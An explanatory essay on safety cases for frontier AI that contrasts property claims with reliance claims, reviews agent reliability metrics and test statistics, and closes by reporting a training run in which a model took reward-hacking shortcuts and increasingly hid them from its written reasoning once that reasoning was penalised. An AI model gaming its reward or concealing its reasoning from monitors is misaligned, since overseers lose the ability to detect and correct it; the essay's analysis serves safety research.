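# From measured properties to justified reliance in safety cases for frontier AI

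## Safety cases, system properties and reliance

A safety case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, often because the law requires it. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have adopted the idea for decisions such as whether to release a new model.

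A safety case for an AI model usually starts from measurements, such as how often the model fails a set of tests, and concludes that it is acceptable for somebody to use the model. The measurements describe the system, but the conclusion also involves a person or organisation, the job they want done and what they could lose if it goes wrong. The safety case therefore needs further claims to connect the measurements to the conclusion, and an author can easily leave them out without noticing.

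### What goes into a safety case

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes three elements of an assurance case: a claim that states the property to be assured, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is normally a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence.

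*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors of British nuclear sites, gives a sample claim that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence might be safety calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning for why those calculations and tests bear on this fuel in this reactor, and under what assumptions. Rushby calls such reasoning inductive because each step gives strong grounds for its claim but not proof. A reader can therefore accept all the evidence in a safety case and still reject its conclusion.

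A safety case also has to state its conditions of use, meaning the tasks, users, tools, safeguards and surroundings its claims cover. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a case to define the operations and plant boundaries it applies to and how long it is valid, which may be the life of the facility or only the few weeks of a temporary modification.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the same requirement to AI models. In its example case, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions), after which the developer has to write a new case. It defines "safe enough" as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more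 deaths. The figures are only illustrative, but somebody has to choose such a threshold, since no test of the model will supply it.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases on that model for the whole offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though the drop may partly reflect other changes the industry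 made after Piper Alpha. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics think safety cases can create a false sense of assurance.

Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it, with no explicit argument. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American type of reactor whose emergency shutdown system depended on computers. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence showed that the safety goals had been met. Even then the argument could be hard to find. Rushby quotes three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s and always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the reasoning. This is partly why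 engineers now often draw the argument as a diagram.

AI developers and governments adopted the method about half a century later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their policies for more capable models when the UK government's AI Security Institute set out its plans in *Safety cases at AISI* in 2024. The institute thought it was not yet possible to write full cases for models significantly more advanced than those of the day, and proposed starting with sketches. Developers have since published safety cases and risk reports, but practice still falls short of the ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) may continue. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and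 says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Safety cases for AI lack some of the conditions that made the method work in the nuclear industry. A British nuclear site licence obliges its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, but AI developers in Britain have no such duty. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) records that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it lists include the absence of safety evidence before release and of independent checks on safety claims.

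Safety cases for frontier AI also have different readers from nuclear ones. A nuclear safety case primarily gives the operator the information it needs to run the plant safely, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation names senior managers among those who rely on it. The organisation that writes the case is therefore largely the one that depends on it. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe for frontier AI, the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. Deployers then build the model into a product or process, and many of them and their customers will depend on the model without having contributed to the case.

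Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions taken throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case for its safety. If they are right, AI safety cases rely unusually heavily on test results, so uncertainty about whether those results will hold in use matters more than it would for an aircraft.

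### Property claims and reliance claims

A property claim is about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Examples are the claim about nuclear fuel and a reported failure rate on a benchmark. A property claim may be hard to establish, but its truth does not depend on who reads it.

A reliance claim is a claim that a named person or organisation (the relying party) would be justified in depending on a system for a named purpose. Whether reliance is justified depends on the relying party's evidence, the consequences of error and the checks the party has. Justified reliance is called warranted reliance.

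An invented example shows the difference. A developer builds an AI agent that handles refund requests for online shops. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or declines the refund. The developer runs it on 1,000 test requests and reports that it made no wrong payments. A retailer reads the report and wants to let the agent pay refunds without an employee approving each payment first. A bank wants to use the same report to justify letting the agent make transfers unattended.

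The developer's result is a narrow property claim that this agent, with these tools and instructions, made no wrong payment on these 1,000 requests. The retailer and the bank each want a reliance claim, which has five parts when stated in full.

| Part of the claim | Retailer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies | The retailer | The bank |
| On which system | The agent, connected to the retailer's payment system | The agent, connected to the bank's transfer system |
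| For what purpose | Paying refunds | Making transfers |
| Under which conditions | Requests from shoppers, with nobody approving each payment | Instructions from account holders and from people posing as them, with nobody approving each transfer |
| At what cost of error | Often about the price of an item | Possibly a customer's savings |

The claim is too vague to judge if any of its parts is missing. The identity of the relying party, for example, determines what evidence and checks are available. Suppose one retailer compares its payments with its returned goods every evening and can recover most mistaken payments, while another makes the comparison once a year. Even if both run the same agent on similar requests, only the first might be justified in letting it pay unattended. The conditions can also change, since some shoppers may start to write different requests once they learn that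 no person reads them.

Rushby explains that American guidance on aircraft systems requires failures to be less probable the more severe their consequences are. Failures that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. A failure rate that is acceptable for a reading light would therefore be unacceptable for the flight controls. Similarly, the refund agent's measured error rate could be low enough for the retailer but far too high for the bank.

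### Dependability, dependence and trust

Engineers were mixing the two kinds of claim in their basic vocabulary long before anyone built AI agents. The standard account of that vocabulary, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), came from work that began with a joint committee on terminology in 1980. It gives two definitions of dependability.

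The older definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It specifies little about the system beyond an ability to deliver some service. Most of it concerns a party who could justifiably trust that service, but it doesn't specify who that party is or what evidence they hold. Under this definition, the same refund agent running the same software could be dependable for the retailer and undependable for the bank at the same time.

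Avižienis and colleagues added the newer definition because real systems sometimes fail, and engineers need a way to decide whether such a system is still dependable. It defines dependability as the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. (In one place the paper has "and" instead of "or", which would let a system with constant trivial failures pass. "Or" seems to be the intended reading, since the paper describes a dependability failure as failures that are too frequent or too severe.) This definition covers the system much more fully than the older one, since engineers can estimate how often a system fails and how badly. It refers to the relying party only through the word "acceptable". But a failure rate is acceptable to someone, for some purpose, and engineers cannot determine whether it is acceptable from the tests that measure it.

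Avižienis and colleagues require a system's specification to include the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for a given environment. A test team can then check the system against those limits without asking who chose them or for whom, so it is easy to treat "dependable" as a plain measurement and overlook the judgement about what is acceptable. If the developer of the refund agent had set a limit with retailers in mind, the bank could read "meets its dependability requirement" and adopt the retailers' judgement about acceptable losses along with the test result.

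Other definitions differ in what they include. One that the paper cites is the probability that a system will operate when needed, which is a property claim. Another, from an engineering standard, is the extent to which a system can be relied upon to perform its tasks correctly under defined conditions and over a defined period. This definition includes the system, the purpose and the conditions, but not the relying party or the consequences of error.

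The dependence of system A on system B is the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence. A system here can include people and organisations, so A might be the retailer's refund department and B the agent. Avižienis and colleagues list three remedies for when B is not dependable enough for A's needs: improve B, reduce A's dependence on it, or add some means of tolerating its failures. Only the first requires changing B. If the retailer capped the size of unattended refunds, for example, its reliance on the agent might become warranted even though every property claim about the agent stayed the same.

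In the same vocabulary, trust is accepted dependence, meaning that A depends on B and someone has judged that level of dependence acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, even written into a contract, or it may be implicit or unthinking, as when a retailer switches on the agent and nobody asks what happens if it pays the wrong person. It may be unwilling, when A has no alternative. A may make the judgement, or someone else may make it on A's behalf, as happens to the bank's customers if the bank decides for them. A blunt measure of trust, proposed with these definitions, is how far A fails to provide means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, a retailer that removes its last human check trusts the agent a great deal, regardless of what evidence it has about the agent.

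Trust in this sense describes the relying party's arrangements, and it can exist without any justification. Theories of trust in AI give more detail about what a person must know for trust to be justified. The 2004 vocabulary covers justification only through the word "justifiably" in the older definition of dependability, and the paper does not explain what would make trust justified.

The retailer and the bank are both considering letting the agent pay unattended, which is close to total dependence at the moment of payment. Both have the same evidence, 1,000 test requests with no wrong payment. Each must work out what else would have to be true, and what it would have to know, to be justified in relying on the agent this way. Part of the answer is a set of bridging claims, which connect a property claim to a reliance claim. One example is the claim that the test requests resemble the requests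 the agent will meet in use. The retailer might be able to check that against its own records, but the bank would first have to explain why tests on refunds are relevant to transfers at all.

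## How reliability, robustness and predictability are measured

The developer of the refund agent reported a single figure, no wrong payments in 1,000 test requests. Most published tests of AI agents also report a single figure, the share of tasks the agent completed, usually from one attempt at each. But two agents that each complete 60% of their tasks can behave very differently. Agent A might complete the same tasks on every attempt and always fail the others, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent B might have a 60% chance of completing each task, so its owner cannot know in advance which attempts will fail.

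In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure such differences. They looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad its failures are. The scheme measures these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, or properties such as uptime that depend mainly on the servers.

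### The experiment

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

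Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. The team then ran the tasks with faults in the tools, with reformatted data and with reworded instructions. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the run for broken rules.

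The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, and combine both benchmarks.

| Metric | What a high score establishes | What a user would still have to know | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Repeated runs of a task end the same way | Whether they end in success | 0.55–0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, kinds of action | The agent uses a similar mix of actions each time | Whether anyone has to audit its steps | 0.77–0.90 |
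| Trajectory consistency, order | It takes those actions in a similar order | Whether the order matters, for instance when undoing a change | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Cost and time vary little between runs | Whether the usual cost fits the budget | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | How often the user's own tools fail, and how | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | Which changes the user's systems will bring | 0.82–1.00 |
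| Prompt robustness | Accuracy holds up when instructions are reworded | How the user's customers actually write | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate on average | Whether anyone sees the confidence and acts on it | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Who handles the doubtful cases | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result | How a confident error compares in cost with a needless check | 0.43–0.84 |
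| Compliance | Few runs break the rules on the judge's list | Whether those are the rules that matter to the user | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm severity | Rule violations are minor when they occur | What such a violation would cost the user | 0.39–0.88 |

### Consistency

For outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is the same as (2*p* − 1)².

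An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has *p* = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because the metric is designed to separate repeatability from ability. The score alone is therefore no reason to use an agent. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent answers 12.9% of questions correctly and another 79.2%, and both score 0.84 for outcome consistency.

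Five runs are also rather few. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs and getting a perfect score for that task. A user who sends it the same kind of request every day would soon see it fail.

The preprint had a mistake in this metric. It estimated the variance with the usual small-sample correction, dividing by one less than the number of runs, but compared the result with an uncorrected maximum. Every task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the software set those scores to zero. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper has the corrected formula. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old one, under which 4 successes in 5 runs would score 0 instead of 0.36.

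The trajectory metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. One compares how often each kind of action occurs, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The other counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. Agents are more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Resource consistency is *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>, where *v* is the average variation (standard deviation divided by mean) in cost, time and similar quantities. A standard deviation of half the mean for every resource gives a score of 0.61.

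Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. They accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

### Robustness

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

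accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1

An agent that completes 50% of its tasks normally and 50% with failing tools scores 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, although it still completes far more tasks than the first agent. One agent on the GAIA page answers only 34.4% of questions correctly but scores 1.00 on all three metrics. The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent still scores 1 if, under changed conditions, it fails ten tasks it normally completes and completes ten it normally fails. That change might matter a great deal to a user who depends on some of those tasks more than others.

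For fault robustness, the team injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, most often a timeout or a server error. Most agents scored close to 1, and the team concluded that they handle technical failures gracefully. However, retries may have fixed most of these faults before they reached the agents. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments ran this way, only about 2% of an agent's tool calls had a lasting fault.

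The environment test changes the form of the data but keeps its meaning. For example, a flight database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or rename its fields. Most agents handled these changes well too, but the test covered only a small part of what happens to real systems and did not include changes such as a new version of a whole interface.

Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The paper's explanation is that an airline task in τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On an open-ended question, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search, and the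 error then grows with each step. If that is right, an agent's good score on a tightly structured task is weak evidence of how it will perform on a more open-ended one.

### Predictability

The predictability metrics compare an agent's confidence with its results. For calibration, the team sorts tasks into ten bands by stated confidence and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the actual success rate. The score is

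1 − the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band

Discrimination is measured by pairing every success with every failure. The score is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, with ties counting as half. Suppose an agent succeeds on three tasks with confidence 90, 80 and 60, and fails on two with confidence 70 and 50. Of the six pairs, only the success at 60 and the failure at 70 have the higher confidence on the failure, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

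An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose Agents C and D both succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent C always reports 70% confidence, so its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its confidence is the same on successes and failures. Agent D reports 95% on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration is lower, at 0.875, but its discrimination is 1, and a user could catch all of its errors by checking every task where it reports less than 50% confidence.

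The Brier score combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent C gets 0.79 and agent D gets 0.97. The scheme uses this score as its overall measure of predictability.

The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds on half its tasks and 0.95 if it succeeds on 95% of them, though in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. The agent with 79.2% accuracy on GAIA has a Brier score of 0.80, lower than the 0.84 or so it would have scored by reporting 79% every time. This is consistent with its discrimination of only 0.57.

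Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, excluding tasks with low stated confidence hardly improved accuracy for most models. For many of these agents, stated confidence could therefore tell users roughly how often to expect errors, but would give them little help in finding those errors.

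The agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, when any refund had already gone out. The paper uses this method because ordinary customers of these models can use it, whereas some alternatives need access to a model's internals. A user who wants to stop doubtful payments would need a rating before they go out, and these scores don't show how good that earlier rating would be.

### Safety

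The safety score has two parts. Compliance is the share of runs in which the judge found no broken rule. On τ-bench the rules cover such things as unauthorised changes, wrong amounts and skipped identity checks. For harm severity, the worst violation in each offending run gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. The combined score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

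or 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average weight.

Suppose an agent breaks no rule in 99% of its runs and commits a violation of the greatest possible severity in the remaining 1%. Its compliance is 0.99, its harm severity score is 0, and its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of runs also gets 0.99. A similar case appears in an earlier set of results on Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, where one agent has a compliance of 0.97 and a harm severity score of 0.25, so its violations averaged between medium and high severity. Its safety score is 0.98.

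Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They want users to treat any loss of safety as a separate, hard constraint. That seems right, but the safety score is also an average, and the example agent would get 0.99 on it. Anyone who applies the constraint should look at the score's two parts, and preferably at the violations themselves.

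The weights also reflect a judgement that one violation of the highest severity is as bad as four of the lowest, whoever it affects. The judge's instructions rate the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10 and label it "high", but the scoring formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. A hospital and a shoe shop would presumably choose different weights, but neither can change the ones used in the published score.

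The most recent models break far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation for every model is a wrong charge or refund.

### The overall score

Overall reliability is the unweighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Across the 15 agents, it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The paper's main finding is that large accuracy gains over two years brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton University's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

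This is partly because a third of the score comes from robustness, where even the worst agent has 0.84, leaving little room for improvement. The separate metrics, such as discrimination on GAIA, are stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion. The average also doesn't show how often an agent is correct, which most users would want to know first. Agents that answer 25.7% and 76.2% of GAIA questions correctly both have an overall reliability of 0.82.

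Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate metrics even for capable agents, because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Agents with equal accuracy can also fail in very different ways, as agents A and B illustrate. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, so their argument holds as long as agents still make errors that matter.

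### Newer models and easy questions

OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 since that study's newest models came out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer and older models from leading providers on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered repeatedly, and the strictest score counts a group only if the model is consistently right across attempts and variants. An agent that always fails would therefore score 0 on this measure, although it gets full marks for outcome consistency.

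The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

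Much of the drop for the best models is expected from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives four right answers in a row about 89% of the time. The strict score is still useful because people tend to read 97% as "nearly always" and forget how quickly errors add up over repeated use.

The results don't show how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because the team selected questions that are unusually hard for AI. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a business that sends a model only text would probably see fewer errors of this kind, though the benchmark doesn't show how many fewer.

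Some apparent model failures are caused by errors in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks, and mistakes in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. On the corrected questions in every benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was right at least once in four attempts over 90% of the time, and its average over single attempts was close to 90% on all but one benchmark. The paper treats that average as a measure of reliability, but it is ordinary accuracy and would not distinguish agent A from agent B. Rabanser and colleagues found a related effect on τ-bench, where calibration improved when they removed the faulty tasks, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

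### Reliability in the engineering sense

Engineers use an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. None of the twelve metrics is such a probability, and Rabanser and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that nobody can yet apply the classical definition to AI agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, no fixed range of tasks and no stable set of conditions. They offer their metrics as a practical substitute while the theory develops.

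Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, which proposes adapting established reliability engineering methods to AI. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. In their view, average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. They count a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person. On GAIA, the first would earn credit and the second would not, because only a match with the reference answer counts. The same agent could therefore be rated more or less reliable depending on which definition of failure a report uses.

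Pan and colleagues also say that changing the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow can make evidence out of date, and that the affected parts then need new tests. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and warn that another could give quite different results. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Using a language model to judge safety raises further reliability concerns, and running the agents at zero temperature may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

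The paper warns against treating high scores as sufficient for deployment. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user doesn't share, and developers can optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults. The paper recommends that organisations use the scores alongside human oversight, trials in a closed environment and monitoring after release. It also argues that how high the scores must be depends on whether a person reviews the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

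## From test results to a claim about the system in use

The refund agent had no failures on 1,000 test requests, but the retailer wants to know how it will handle the new requests that arrive next week, about 2,000 a day. To infer that from the test results, the retailer needs enough tests, tests that measure the right thing, conditions close to the real ones, and an agent that behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

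### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of making a wrong payment on every request, and its errors are independent. The probability that it handles *n* requests without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 1%, the chance of handling 1,000 requests without an error would be about 0.004%. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be about 37%, so an error-free run would not be surprising.

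Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have given the observed result less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%. At 2,000 refunds a day, the tests don't rule out about six wrong payments a day.

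The true rate could still be zero, because six a day is the upper limit set by the test, not an estimate of the likely rate. The 95% describes the method, in that a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 0.3% or more. The chance that the rate is below 0.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it would also depend on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test.

| Clean tests in a row | Error rate excluded | Wrong payments not excluded |
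|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | Six a day |
| 6,000 | Above 0.05% | One a day |
| 42,000 | Above 0.007% | One a week |
| 2.2 million | Above 0.00014% | One a year |

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 tests are independent, but test writers often make a large set by varying a few templates. If the developer wrote 50 basic requests and made 20 versions of each by changing the names and prices, the agent may handle all 20 versions in the same way. In the worst case there are only 50 independent tests, and the bound rises to 5.8%, or 116 wrong payments a day. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the developer got it by fixing the agent's failures and rerunning the same tests, because the fixes may work only for those particular requests.

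An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate on one kind of request. Suppose 1% of real requests are attempts at fraud and the test set has the same mix, so it contains ten of them. If the system handles all ten correctly, that rules out only an error rate above 26% on fraud attempts. With 20 fraud attempts a day, about five fraudulent payments a day would still be possible, and these are probably the payments the retailer worries about most.

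The developer can address this by testing rare cases where failure is costly more often than they occur in use. If 300 of the 1,000 tests were fraud attempts and the system passed them all, the bound for fraud would fall to about 1%, or one payment every five days. With only 700 tests left for ordinary requests, their bound would rise slightly, from 0.3% to 0.43%. That seems a good trade for most products, but the developer has to know which failures are costly, and these differ between a retailer and a bank.

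### Very low failure rates

Running more tests is practical for the retailer, which may be able to afford 6,000 or even 42,000 automated tests. It is impractical for an aircraft's flight controls, where a common target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that the controls meet that target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

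Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, drew this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in 100 million runs. But Butler and Finelli showed that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the approach was meant to save. Developers who use one language model to monitor another face the same difficulty, because models with similar training may miss the same things.

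Littlewood and Strigini came at the question from the side of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident an observer should be after seeing a system run without failure, given no strong prior opinion about it. Their answer was that a system that has worked for some period has roughly an even chance of working for another period of the same length. For the refund agent, if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of no wrong payment in the next *m* requests is

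(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 2,000, the probability that the agent makes no wrong payments on its first day is one in three. On these assumptions, it would more likely than not make at least one.

To justify a stronger claim than test results alone can support, an observer needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence has some value, but thought it far too weak to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

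Later work has tried to make more use of that other evidence. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo considered separately the possibility that a program contains no relevant fault. An observer who is 90% sure of that in advance and then sees *n* clean runs can be at least 97% sure that the next *n* runs will be clean too, whatever the failure rate would be if there were a fault. The observer without an opinion can be only 50% sure. This works for a short program that engineers can check line by line. It is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure that a language model has no faults, but they might well be that sure about a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund above the purchase price.

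*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a method for forecasting rare harmful answers from language models. A model that gives a harmless answer to a question might still have had a one in a million chance of giving a harmful one. The method estimates that chance for each test question, looks at how the highest values grow as the number of questions rises, and extrapolates to many more questions. Tests in which nothing went wrong therefore still provide information. The forecast assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it can't account for users changing what they ask.

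None of this comes close to Buhl and colleagues' illustrative threshold of less than one mass-casualty event in ten million years. Testing that directly would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A safety case with a threshold like this has to rest mainly on reasoning about how the harm could occur, and tests can support only the individual steps.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

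An agent that declined every request would also make no wrong payments in 1,000 tests, or in a million. If the developer's report counts only wrong payments, readers can't tell this useless agent from a good one.

The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes an audit of ten popular benchmarks for agents. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A benchmark that checks only the final state of a database will pass an idle agent whenever the right response is to change nothing. The audit found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks.

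Caban separates several kinds of evidence for construct validity. One is coverage, or whether the tests sample everything the label implies rather than only the parts that are easy to score. Another is whether scores agree with an outside standard, ideally performance in real use. A third is whether scores correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones. If the refund agent's score rose whenever customers wrote longer messages, the test might be partly measuring message length.

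Google has given an unusually clear example of a measure that failed. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. A natural way to track it is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, since models often state there that they are going to cheat. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

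Over the run, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Anyone following only the discussion figure would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so counting shortcut-related terms was a fairly good measure of cheating at the start and a much worse one by the end.

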